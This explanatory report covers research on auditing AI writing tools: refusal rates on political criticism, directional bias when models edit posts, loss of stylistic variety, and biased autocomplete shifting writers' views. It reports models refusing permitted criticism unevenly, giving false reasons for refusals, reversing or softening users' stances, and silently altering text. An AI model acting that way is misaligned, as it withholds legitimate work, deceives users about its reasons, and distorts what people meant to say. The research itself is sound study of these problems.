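Grok was about 24 percentage points more likely to back a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (estimate 0.24, 95% credible interval 0.09 to 0.38). A similar measure of how often Grok contradicted posts also leaned towards the pro-life side, but by only 0.04.

This result alone would not show that X's instructions were responsible, because the pro-life posts might have made claims that were easier to support, or Grok might have already leaned that way. To isolate the effect of the instructions, the researchers reran the test four times, each time leaving out a different one of the prompt's four guidelines. The guideline asking for context and backstory made the claims more neutral, and the one asking for scientific studies made them less neutral.

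The third guideline for Grok was "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". ("Based" is approving internet slang for an opinion held without regard for what others think.) Adding it to the other three led to more pro-life claims and fewer pro-choice and neutral ones. It accounted for 0.20 of the support bias (interval 0.11 to 0.28). Without it, neither bias was statistically significant.

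The 0.20 is stronger evidence than the 0.24 because it comes from comparing Grok's claims about the same posts with and without one sentence of instructions, so differences between the pro-life and pro-choice posts can't explain it. The study has limits, though. All the posts dated from 2016 and were about one subject, a model did the classifying, and the researchers recreated the feature through xAI's paid access to Grok instead of recording what X showed its users. A result that isn't statistically significant also doesn't rule out a small bias.

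X controls this norm in the sense that matters for governance, since it could delete the sentence at any time, but it may not have intended the effect. The guideline is public but doesn't mention abortion, and few people would have predicted from its wording which side it would favour. The effect depends on Grok associating "challenging mainstream narratives" with pro-life claims, which it presumably learned to do in training. The same sentence might push another model in a different direction, so an auditor would need to repeat the test whenever X changed the prompt or the model.

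## Measuring what a tool refuses to write

Refusals are the easiest speech norms to count. An auditor sends a tool many requests and checks whether it wrote each text, without needing to know whether training, a system prompt or a filter caused a refusal. The percentage of requests refused can still mislead people because it depends on which requests the auditor chose and what the auditor counted as a refusal.

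### Designing the test

The requests used to test a tool should be lawful but contested. An auditor learns little from asking for a bomb threat, which almost everyone wants a tool to refuse, or a thank-you note, which almost no tool refuses. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025), of The Future of Free Speech, wrote 64 prompts on subjects such as transgender athletes in women's sport, the origin of COVID-19 and responsibility for the war in Ukraine. They left out anything illegal or likely to create legal liability. They picked the subjects by consensus, so another team might have found different refusal rates.

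Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University, who wrote a companion chapter for Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, tried to avoid hand-picking questions. They drew 50 headlines at random from 30 news sites popular in the United States and had language models turn them into 264 questions. The automated method produced some requests that few writers would make, such as one for a post arguing that event organisers should not always put safety first.

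An auditor needs to pair each request with one that differs only in the side it takes or the country it concerns. If a tool won't write a post blaming Ukraine for the war, the auditor needs to check whether it will write one blaming Russia. A tool that refuses only one of these posts favours a side, but it may just avoid the subject if it refuses both. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) made this comparison between countries, for instance by asking for the same protest flyer about the kings of Thailand and the United Kingdom.

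The auditor also has to repeat each request, because a model can answer it differently each time. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models to repeat Wikipedia articles and recorded when they refused. After OpenAI's GPT-4.1 began refusing some articles about abortion, they sent it several articles 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated article. It had never refused "Anti-abortion movements" in earlier rounds but now refused it 75 times, so an auditor who asked only once could have recorded either a refusal or an answer.

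The next step is to define a refusal. "I can't help with that" is easy to recognise, but a tool can also evade the task. Suppose the tenant asks for a post criticising the council and instead gets a guide to making housing complaints. The Oversight Board would count that as a refusal, because its definition covered flyers that praised the target or stayed neutral, and satirical poems with no negative points. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues counted answers that contradicted the request as refusals, but not those that did the task and added counterarguments. Dai and colleagues mostly searched for error codes and phrases such as "I can't repeat", so they would have missed the housing guide.

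A program usually sorts the answers when there are thousands of them, and people need to check its work. The Oversight Board used 1,090 hand-labelled responses to build its classifiers, then tested them on 390 others. Two reviewers labelled each of those 390 without seeing the program's decision, and they agreed with each other almost perfectly. The program matched the final human label in 380 cases. It missed five refusals and wrongly flagged five answers that complied, so its errors did not change the overall refusal rate.

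### Political criticism in ten jurisdictions

The Oversight Board makes binding decisions about content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and Meta funds it through an independent trust. One of the ten models the Board tested was Meta's, but Meta had no role in the research. The other nine came from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

The Board chose five jurisdictions that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. It called these restrictive. Its five permissive jurisdictions, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, either have no such laws or rarely enforce them. In each place, it chose four targets: a named leader, a high office, an institution and the government as a whole. It made seven requests about each target and repeated each one five times:

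10 models × 10 jurisdictions × 4 targets × 7 requests × 5 repeats = 14,000

Technical failures removed 476 of these, leaving 13,524 responses, all from March 2026.

Two of the seven requests, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick, were for ordinary political criticism. The models refused 14% of these requests for permissive jurisdictions and 34% for restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Oversight Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions (95% interval 2.8 to 27.1). Odds are the number of refusals divided by the number of texts written, so this doesn't mean 8.6 times as many refusals. The interval is wide, probably because the comparison involves only ten jurisdictions.

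The other five requests showed no such gap. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether a leader had done a good job, and the models refused 41% of these for both groups. Two asked for a justification of violence against the target or a limerick depicting or endorsing it, and the models refused 94% of these for permissive jurisdictions and 92% for restrictive ones. The gap appeared when someone asked for critical text to use, so the models were not simply more reluctant to discuss Thailand or China.

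The Board could not tell what caused the gap. It suggests biases in the training data, post-training and companies' worries about legal risk as possible causes, possibly in combination. Concern for the user's safety is another possible cause. The Board sent its requests from Australia and argues that the models extend repressive laws to people in free countries, such as someone organising a protest in Brisbane. But the flyer request began "There is a protest in" followed by the name of the jurisdiction, and nothing in it indicated that the user was elsewhere. A model that assumed the user was in Bangkok had a reason for caution, since the flyer could lead to prosecution.

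The opinion requests offer some support for this explanation. Of the rationales models generated for why people should not protest against a restrictive government, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive governments. A model's rationale is weak evidence of a cause, but a follow-up test could easily check this explanation by adding to the request that the protest will take place in Brisbane.

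Law alone doesn't easily explain the results for Taiwan. It strongly protects free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions, above one of the restrictive ones. The gap between Taiwan and the other four permissive jurisdictions was largest for Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of requests to criticize Taiwanese targets and 47.5% of requests about the other four, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% and 7.5%. (The Board calls these models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.) Taiwan has no law against such criticism for the models to have absorbed, so they may have treated it as a sensitive subject because of its dispute with China. Turkey was an exception in the other direction, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer requested against President Erdoğan.

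The Board's Taiwan figures for some other models may be unreliable. Its table shows that Gemini 3 Flash refused 25% of the requests about Taiwan, but according to its text, the model refused none for any jurisdiction. The numbers would agree if several row labels were in the wrong order. The Claude figures are consistent with the text.

### Why results need to be reported by model

An average of 34% could come from ten models that each refuse about a third of requests. The Oversight Board found something quite different. Eight of the models refused flyers and limericks at these rates:

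| Model | Permissive jurisdictions | Restrictive jurisdictions | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% | 28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% | 29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% | 43 |

Two of the ten models refused nothing, and a third refused almost equally for both groups. Without the two that refused nothing, the average refusal rates would rise to about 42.5% for restrictive jurisdictions and 17.5% for the other group. The two models missing from the table, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini, pulled the averages up. For ten models to average 34% on requests about restrictive jurisdictions, their rates must add up to 340. The eight in the table add up to 208, so the other two must have averaged a refusal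 rate of about two-thirds.

Averages by company would also be misleading, because Google made both Gemini 3 Flash, which refused nothing, and Gemini 3 Pro, which had one of the larger gaps. A company choosing a model for its writing tool would need the figure for that exact model.

The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how much data stands behind one row. Leaving aside the few technical failures, each group contained:

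5 jurisdictions × 4 targets × 2 requests × 5 repeats = 200 requests

At 16%, the model refused about 32 of the 200 requests about permissive jurisdictions. At 59%, it refused about 118 of the 200 about restrictive ones. The gap is therefore 86 refusals, or 43 percentage points. If all 200 requests in each group were independent, the usual 95% margin of error for the gap would be:

1.96 × √(0.16 × 0.84 / 200 + 0.59 × 0.41 / 200) ≈ 0.085

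That gives a range of about 34 to 52 points. But the 200 requests in each group were not independent, because they were only 40 different requests sent five times each. Replacing 200 with 40 in the formula is more cautious and widens the range to about 24 to 62 points. The gap is still far too large to be due to chance, although a different set of countries could produce a different gap.

### Explanations that don't match the behaviour

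Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against each of King Vajiralongkorn of Thailand, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia and President Xi Jinping of China. It also refused four of five against Erdoğan, writing at one point that its rule covered "any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

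Every model except Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash at some point claimed that it could not produce material against particular political leaders, then produced some against others. As far as the Oversight Board could tell, no such rule existed. Some refusals cited local law instead. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, replied that it could not write anything that violated Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to the monarchy. Local law may be closer to the real cause, but the Board warns that none of the models' explanations is reliable.

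Models also gave doubtful reasons for refusing to copy text. In the study by Dai and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mentioned length in almost 70% of its refusals. In one of these, it refused to copy the Wikipedia article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, which was long, but the model had repeated longer articles more than 380 times. Other refusals cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence allows anyone to copy its text with attribution.

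A false explanation makes a norm harder to see even when the refusal is obvious. A writer who is told that the tool never criticises politicians has no reason to suspect that it would have criticised a different one. The writer may also assume that every competing tool has the same rule, although Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash would have written the flyer. A bare "I can't help with that" is less polite but doesn't mislead anyone. The Board wants companies to tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer. To do so, companies would first have to find out which answers were affected.

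### Whether refusals have fallen

Only three companies have before-and-after refusal rates on similar political requests. *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2024) reports the earlier test, from February 2024. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues ran a larger version on eight models in August and September 2025. Between the two tests, Anthropic's refusal rate fell from 64% to 27%, Google's from 54% to 9%, and OpenAI's from 29% to 20%. OpenAI's smaller change is less certain than the other two because the researchers added prompts for the 2025 test and sent each one only once.

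By 2025, all three companies' models set out the arguments for any position in the test when asked. They refused only some requests for a Facebook post, which is closer to what people use a writing tool for. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 42% of these requests, GPT-5 refused 32% and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 15%. Anthropic's model had refused all of them in 2024.

The other five models had no 2024 results to compare with. xAI's Grok 4 refused nothing, and the Llama and Mistral models refused 5% of prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 20% and Alibaba's Qwen3 47%. Only the two Chinese models sometimes refused even to list arguments, always on subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre.

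In Greene and Shapiro's companion test, by contrast, GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 refused no requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash was in both tests, so the choice of requests probably explains much of the difference. The companion test used questions from ordinary headlines, which were less likely to prompt refusals than the controversial subjects chosen for the other test.

Some models wrote posts that argued the opposite of what they were asked to. When asked for a post answering "no" to a question, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote one answering "yes" 22% of the time. In one case, GPT-4o was asked to argue that suspending a professor for online comments about Gaza would not infringe academic freedom, but it defended academic freedom instead. When asked for a "yes" post, GPT-4o wrote a "no" post 11% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 did so 13% of the time.

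GPT-4o, one of the four models tested, also classified each post's stance, and it agreed with human coders 89% of the time. Classification errors could therefore explain some of the mismatches, but they are unlikely to explain most of the 22%, because the same classifier found only 6% for Grok and 3% for Gemini on the same task. Some mismatches may also have been misunderstandings, since the questions were often worded as if the headline's view were correct and the models had to argue against it. Whatever the cause, counting only outright refusals would have given both models a perfect score.

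Dai and colleagues found that the refusal rate fell between two OpenAI models during the summer of 2025. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat 3.9% of some 3,100 Wikipedia articles, and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. However, GPT-5 often summarized the text or cut a disturbing passage instead of refusing, and the researchers left these responses out of the rate. Part of the fall may therefore be a change from open refusals to summaries and cuts, which are harder for a writer to notice. When asked to repeat a text about Taiwan, DeepSeek's model went further and produced a different one that called the island an "inalienable part of China".

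On balance, refusals of contested requests fell at Anthropic and Google between early 2024 and September 2025, and probably at OpenAI. The Oversight Board's figures can't show whether that trend continued into 2026, because the Board made different requests and tested different versions. They do show that a model can refuse few requests overall but many on a particular subject. Meta reported that Llama 4 refused less than 2% of debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3, yet Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of the Board's requests for criticism in restrictive jurisdictions. None of these tests covers a model released after March 2026.

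### Reading a refusal rate

The 2025 and 2026 studies all reached the models through an API, a programming interface that lets software send requests directly, while the 2024 test focused on the chatbots on companies' websites. A consumer app may add its own system prompt and filters, which could make it stricter. The Oversight Board switched off the hosting companies' optional safety filters and told every model to follow the user's instructions exactly, so its figures describe the models more than any finished product. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues compared the two routes with 12 prompts per model and found no significant difference, but the sample was too small to detect a subtle one.

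Results also go out of date, sometimes within weeks. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% in the second half of August 2025, while GPT-5's did not rise. OpenAI had announced no change, but the researchers suggest that the company may have responded to outside pressure over the war in Gaza. However, each topic had only about ten articles, so the rise amounts to roughly four more refusals by a model that often gave inconsistent answers. Auditors can tell a lasting change from noise by recording the exact model version and date and repeating the test when a rate jumps.

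Tests in English can miss norms that appear in other languages. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) contrasts the Board's English-only requests with a study that questioned chatbots in several languages. ChatGPT answered that China generally isn't considered a democracy when asked in English, but that this depends on the definition of democracy when asked in Chinese. When Dai and colleagues first tried a passage about Taiwan on DeepSeek, it refused in Chinese, English, Spanish and French but not in Russian. A person who drafts in two languages may therefore encounter different norms in each, even with the same tool.

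The last mistake is to treat every refusal as wrong. Gemini 3 Flash wrote every flyer and limerick that the Oversight Board requested, but it also wrote justifications for violence against leaders and institutions 46% of the time, which many people would prefer a tool to refuse. A company may also have sound commercial reasons to keep its product out of political campaigning, and someone who wants a flyer can go elsewhere. If the company applies that choice evenly, as GPT-5.2 nearly did with rates of 23% and 24%, it resembles a print shop that turns down all political work. A model that writes the flyer against one king but refuses it against another is harder to defend on those grounds, particularly if its replies state that it treats all kings alike.

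## Measuring how a tool changes a writer's text

An auditor who counts only refusals will miss most of what a rewriting tool does, because the tool usually completes the task. When Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine models to improve posts on contested subjects, eight refused less than 2% of the time, and the ninth, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused 9% of the time. A refusal test would rate nearly all of these models as permissive, but some of them often returned a post that took the opposite side from the original.

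### Calculating directional bias

To measure a change in stance, an auditor scores each text before and after the tool edits it. The scale runs from 0 for a text that is against something to 1 for a text in favour. Directional bias is the average change:

directional bias = average of (stance after − stance before)

Suppose a city plans a new parking charge. One resident writes a post in favour, which scores 0.80, and another writes a post against, which scores 0.20. A tool edits both, and the scores become 0.75 and 0.35. (These numbers are invented.) The changes are −0.05 and +0.15, so the bias is:

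(−0.05 + 0.15) / 2 = +0.05

Both posts moved towards the middle, but the opponent's moved three times as far as the supporter's. Together they now lean slightly towards the charge, although the softening could pass for even-handed.

The sample needs equal numbers of texts from each side. A second tool might soften both sides equally, turning every 0.80 into 0.70 and every 0.20 into 0.30. With one post from each side, its measured bias is zero. With three opponents for every supporter, the average change is (−0.10 + 3 × 0.10) / 4 = +0.05, so the tool wrongly appears to favour the charge.

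Directional bias leaves out moderation and reversal, which a writer would care about. Moderation is how far texts move towards the midpoint of 0.5. In the parking example, the average distance from the midpoint falls from 0.30 to 0.20. Reversal occurs when a text crosses the midpoint. A tool that turned 0.80 into 0.20 and 0.20 into 0.80 would have no directional bias, although it would have misrepresented both residents. An auditor therefore needs to report all three measures.

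### Editing posts on contested topics

Tsirtsis and colleagues used this approach on 13 topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and school uniforms. In one task, models turned single-sentence arguments into posts. In the other, they improved real posts from Twitter (now X) on six of the topics. The requests were ordinary, such as "Make the following post more engaging", and a system prompt told the models to keep "the user's voice and meaning".

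For their main results on improved posts, the researchers took up to 200 posts from each side of each topic and left out any rewrite that reversed the writer's stance, reasoning that few people would publish one. Even so, Google's Gemma 3 12B shifted posts on all six topics, against atheism and in favour of legal abortion, feminism, concern about climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The other models showed broadly similar patterns, though the bias was not statistically significant for a few combinations of model and topic.

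A shift towards both Clinton and Trump is hard to explain as a partisan lean. Some of the bias may come from upbeat wording, which would weaken an attack on almost anything. But upbeat wording can't explain all of it, because the models also tended to shift arguments about the death penalty towards opposing it.

The researchers reported reversals separately. These are the rates for Gemma 3 12B and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model they tested:

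| Topic and task | Gemma: against to in favour | Gemma: in favour to against | Luna: against to in favour | Luna: in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism, improving | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Climate change, improving | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion, improving | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Atheism, improving | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Gun control, drafting | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
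| Death penalty, drafting | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |

Luna reversed far fewer posts than Gemma, and its few reversals on atheism were mostly in the opposite direction. Across the nine models, reversals were most common where the main analysis had found a bias, and they usually matched the direction of that bias. Including them did not change the overall conclusions.

Some reversals seem to happen because the model misses a joke. One person wrote "ice cracking in the summer?? SO ALARMING", followed by a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Mistral's Ministral model took the alarm literally and returned a post about new research on Arctic ice with the hashtag #ClimateAction. A writer can easily spot a reversal, but is probably more likely to miss a shift from 0.20 to 0.35.

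The models' stated opinions had a correlation of 0.41 with their editing bias, though atheism was an exception. Squaring that correlation shows that stated opinions account for only about 17% of the differences in editing bias across models and topics. Political questionnaires for chatbots are therefore a poor substitute for an editing test, though they are much easier to run.

Eight of the nine models tested were open, and none was Claude or Gemini. The results are good evidence that directional bias is common in editing, but they don't show how large the bias is in the most popular writing tools.

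### How far to trust a stance score

Tsirtsis and colleagues scored stance with five classifiers for each topic. Each classifier compared a text with the average of the texts people had labelled in favour and the average of those labelled against. Combined, the classifiers matched the human labels on 87% of the Twitter posts. Agreement ranged from 82% on feminism to 92% on climate change.

Errors of that size especially affect the reversal rates. The researchers started with posts that the classifiers had scored correctly, so any new error had to be in the rewritten version, where it would look like a reversal. The classifiers were wrong about 18% of the feminism posts, so error could account for much of Luna's 18.8% reversal rate on that topic, but Gemma's 60.8% is too high to explain that way.

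The score also measures how confident the classifiers are that a text is in favour, which isn't quite the same as how strongly the text argues. A tool that makes a vague post clearer can change the score a lot without making the writer's view stronger. If the tool clarified posts on both sides equally, the changes would roughly cancel out in a balanced sample, so the average is more reliable than the score of any single post.

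The labels for atheism are imprecise. The posts labelled as against atheism include a list of biblical commandments and a joke by someone worried about ending up as a vicar. Neither mentions atheism, so the scale may partly measure how religious a text sounds. The atheism exception could be real, but it is less certain than the results for topics on which people had stated a position.

Classifiers can also be less accurate on a kind of text they weren't built for. Those built from formal arguments about abortion were 84% accurate on tweets, compared with 88% for those built from tweets. The drop is small, but the test covered only one topic in one language. The researchers suggest repeating the work with human participants. It would be easier to have people label a sample of the edited texts, as the Oversight Board's reviewers did with refusals. The auditor should report the error rate for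 each side separately, because a classifier that mislabels one side's texts more often will make a neutral tool look biased.

### Drafting from an instruction

When a person asks for a draft, there is no earlier text to compare it with. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, looked instead for a default stance, meaning the position a model usually takes when nobody has asked for one. They built 3,916 request templates, such as "write a blog about", from real conversations with chatbots. They then combined these with 212 political issues, each in a neutral, positive and negative wording:

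3,916 × 212 × 3 = 2,490,576 prompts

They ran a smaller set on eight models in November 2024, using 1,000 of the templates. All eight models are now old, so the method is more useful than the figures. When prompts were worded neutrally, at least half of GPT-4o mini's drafts had the same stance on 180 of the 212 issues. That stance was neutral or ambivalent on 69 of these issues and clearly positive or negative on the other 111.

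The list includes 25 issues such as domestic violence and white supremacy, on which few people want an even-handed essay, so a default stance isn't always a fault. But GPT-4o mini also wrote positively by default about gender-inclusive language, which divides Americans. The researchers had data on US voters' opinions for 20 issues, and on 17 of them the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. The voters were volunteers on a quiz website, and the 20 issues may not be typical of American politics.

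GPT-4o mini usually took a side when told to, writing consistently positive texts on 167 issues and consistently negative texts on 197. However, on 77 issues in the first group and 86 in the second, it usually added a point for the other side. That might improve a school essay, but it wouldn't improve a campaign leaflet. The model's default stance also affected what it wrote when asked for the opposite one. The more often it praised an issue by default, the less often it wrote a wholly negative text on request (r = −0.65).

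Röttger and colleagues used one of the eight models, Llama 3.1 70B, to classify all the drafts. It almost never misclassified a text in favour as a text against, but it often confused one-sided texts with those that contained a small concession. The figures on hedging depend on that distinction, so they are less reliable than the figures on direction.

In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment on money and happiness, the main change was towards neutrality. They randomly assigned 100 people to write with or without access to a model. Among those who let it write much of their essay, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher in relative terms than in the group without access (a share of 30%, for example, would become about 51%). Participants with access chose how much to use the model, and people with no firm view may have been more willing to leave the essay to it, so the experiment doesn't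 show that heavy use caused the whole increase. Those who used it lightly, for advice or information, wrote essays much like those of the group without access.

Drafting with a tool can also change what a text emphasises, which a scale from "against" to "in favour" doesn't measure. Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 18,000 peer reviews from a 2026 machine-learning conference, using papers that had one review by a person and one that a detection program attributed to AI. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, while the AI-generated reviews were 136% more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the work. Neither emphasis is wrong, but a conference that relied on AI reviews would reward different papers.

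Sentence completion falls between drafting and editing. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied 1,291 sessions with a deliberately biased completion tool. They found that topics the tool suggested tended to appear in the finished essays, though the writers they interviewed felt in full control.

### Loss of variety in style

A writing tool can make its users sound alike without changing any of their opinions. Comparing one original with its rewrite won't reveal this, a limitation that *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) identifies in current methods of measuring linguistic diversity. Each polished letter may be good on its own, so an auditor has to compare many of them with one another to detect the loss of variety.

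In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues had three models polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. They scored the complexity of the writing in each text and compared the variance, or spread, of the scores before and after polishing. Where the change was statistically significant, the variance fell by 21% to 50%. When Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories, for example, it fell from 0.0091 to 0.0045. The variance rose when the same model corrected grammar in the abstracts, but that rise could have been due to chance.

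The three models are now old, but Sourati and colleagues also found signs of the same trend in published writing. After ChatGPT's release, the variance fell in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts. AI writing tools may not be the only cause, because the decline in the abstracts had begun years earlier, and the amount of AI-written text did not significantly predict the decline in local news.

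*Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) tested newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model rewrote 300 first-person stories under three different instructions, for a total of 2,700 rewrites. Van Nuenen measured 13 features of style chosen from earlier research. When the models were told to improve the story, each feature moved in the same direction across all three. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by 67%. One writer's "I can't stop crying" became "I cannot stop crying".

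Replacing "improve" with "rewrite" made almost no difference, so the models produced this style even without a request for better prose, which could imply a wish for more formality. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the average size of the changes by 32%. This request did more to limit what the models added, such as emotional words, than to protect what they tended to remove, such as the word "I". In one case, Claude responded to it by making a plain anecdote more literary, adding the line "Something inside me shifted."

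The models differed in how much they changed a writer's style. Van Nuenen tested whether software could match each rewrite to its original by style alone. It succeeded for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites but only 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, against 0.3% by chance. The stories averaged 244 words, which is short for such a test. A writer who moved from Gemini to GPT-5.4 would therefore keep more of their own style, but the changes would still be in the same direction. It isn't clear how many of these changes an ordinary reader would notice.

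### Dialect and cultural style

People also express themselves through dialect and their culture's manners, such as how directly they make a request. A tool that regularly replaces these applies a speech norm, even if it keeps the writer's argument. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha found that AI suggestions pushed writing towards Western styles and reduced its cultural nuance.

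Evidence on dialect is thinner. Van Nuenen did not test dialect separately, but found the largest changes in transcribed speech, the kind of text most likely to contain it. One speaker, a health insurance executive, had talked about what costs were "gonna be", which Gemini changed to "accurately forecasting healthcare costs".

Sourati and colleagues also studied group style by training software to predict facts about authors from their writing. After models rewrote the texts, the predictions became less accurate, and the wrong ones skewed towards older, male and Democratic authors. The software could misclassify a Republican's text as a Democrat's because its style had changed, even if its argument had not, so the last result doesn't mean that the models changed anyone's politics.

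Some writers will welcome this. As Sourati and colleagues acknowledge, hiding clues to a person's identity can protect them from discrimination, and the Singlish speaker in Keating's account of copyediting might choose standard English for a journal. But writers can make that choice only if they notice the change. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* raises the possibility that native English speakers are better at spotting and removing a model's unnatural style words. If so, the writers whose style changes most may also have the most trouble noticing it.

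The likely cause is an imbalance in the training text. *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* argues that developers could reduce such problems by training on text that better represents a language's dialects and registers. That would help a model produce a dialect, but developers would still have to train it to preserve a writer's dialect.

### Why researchers disagree about meaning

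Sourati and colleagues concluded that models keep a text's core content when they polish it, and van Nuenen concluded that models change a text's form more than its content. Abdulhai and colleagues, however, concluded that models significantly alter meaning, even when told to correct only the grammar. All three studies relied partly on embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are.

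Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared the rewrites with. Van Nuenen used the same embedding model as Abdulhai and colleagues. He found that rewrites averaged 0.84 to 0.90 in similarity to their originals, where 1 means identical, while random pairs of texts scored 0.22, so by that standard the models preserved a great deal. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the models' edits of 86 student essays with the students' own revisions. The students made smaller changes in many different directions, while the models made larger ones that mostly went the same way. Both findings can be true, since a rewrite may keep most of a text and still change far more than its author would have.

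A high similarity score is weak evidence that a tool has preserved an argument. In Sourati and colleagues' study, 87% of the scores were above 0.95, but "the council should act" and "the council should not act" share nearly all their words and may score as very similar. So may two versions of an essay that differ by one "perhaps". Auditors therefore need to measure stance separately from similarity.

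The kind of text matters too, because a story about a break-up or a research abstract often takes no position that a tool could change. The student essays and the posts on abortion and feminism were written to argue for one.

The prompts in the grammar test also complicate the result. Abdulhai and colleagues told the models to fix only the grammar, but also gave them an expert's comments on each essay's claims and evidence as well as its wording. A model that changed the argument may have been acting on those comments. The comments are unlikely to explain all the changes, because the models used even more emotional language when the researchers left the comments out of the tests of general and minimal edits. When told to make only minimal edits, the models still cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, whereas the students' own revisions typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%.

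The evidence that models shift style in a common direction is therefore stronger than the evidence that a simple grammar check changes what people argue. An auditor could test whether a particular product's grammar check does this by running it on argumentative texts, with no other comments or instructions, and asking readers to write down the conclusion of each version without telling them which one was edited.

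## Testing the effects on writers, readers and public opinion

When a tool moves a post from 0.20 to 0.35 on a stance scale, the change may have no further effect. The writer may keep the same opinion, readers may not notice, and millions of small shifts may cancel out. Researchers have run experiments on writers and readers, but they have only a mathematical model of the effect on whole populations.

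### What writers come to believe

Most of the evidence on how AI writing tools affect writers' own opinions comes from tools that complete sentences. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post on whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant set up to argue one side. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it. They were also more likely to hold that opinion in a survey afterwards.

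Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026, with 2,582 participants in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another used a word processor in which GPT-3.5 suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which writers could accept by pressing tab. A third group wrote without suggestions but first read a fixed list of the model's arguments. Everyone then completed a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to hide the study's purpose.

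The people who wrote with suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than those who wrote alone. That is about an eighth of the scale's range. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the fixed list, so the information in the arguments can't account for all of the shift.

About 30% of the writers who were shown suggestions accepted none of them, and their opinions shifted too. These writers were not a random sample, because they had chosen to reject every suggestion. But they probably liked the suggestions less than other participants did, which should have made a shift among them harder to find.

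In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. They then assigned each person at random to write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 made suggestions that leaned conservative or liberal, depending on the topic. Writers' opinions moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, while the control group's did not move.

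The researchers had made the suggestions one-sided on purpose, but few participants noticed. Roughly three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced their thinking. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

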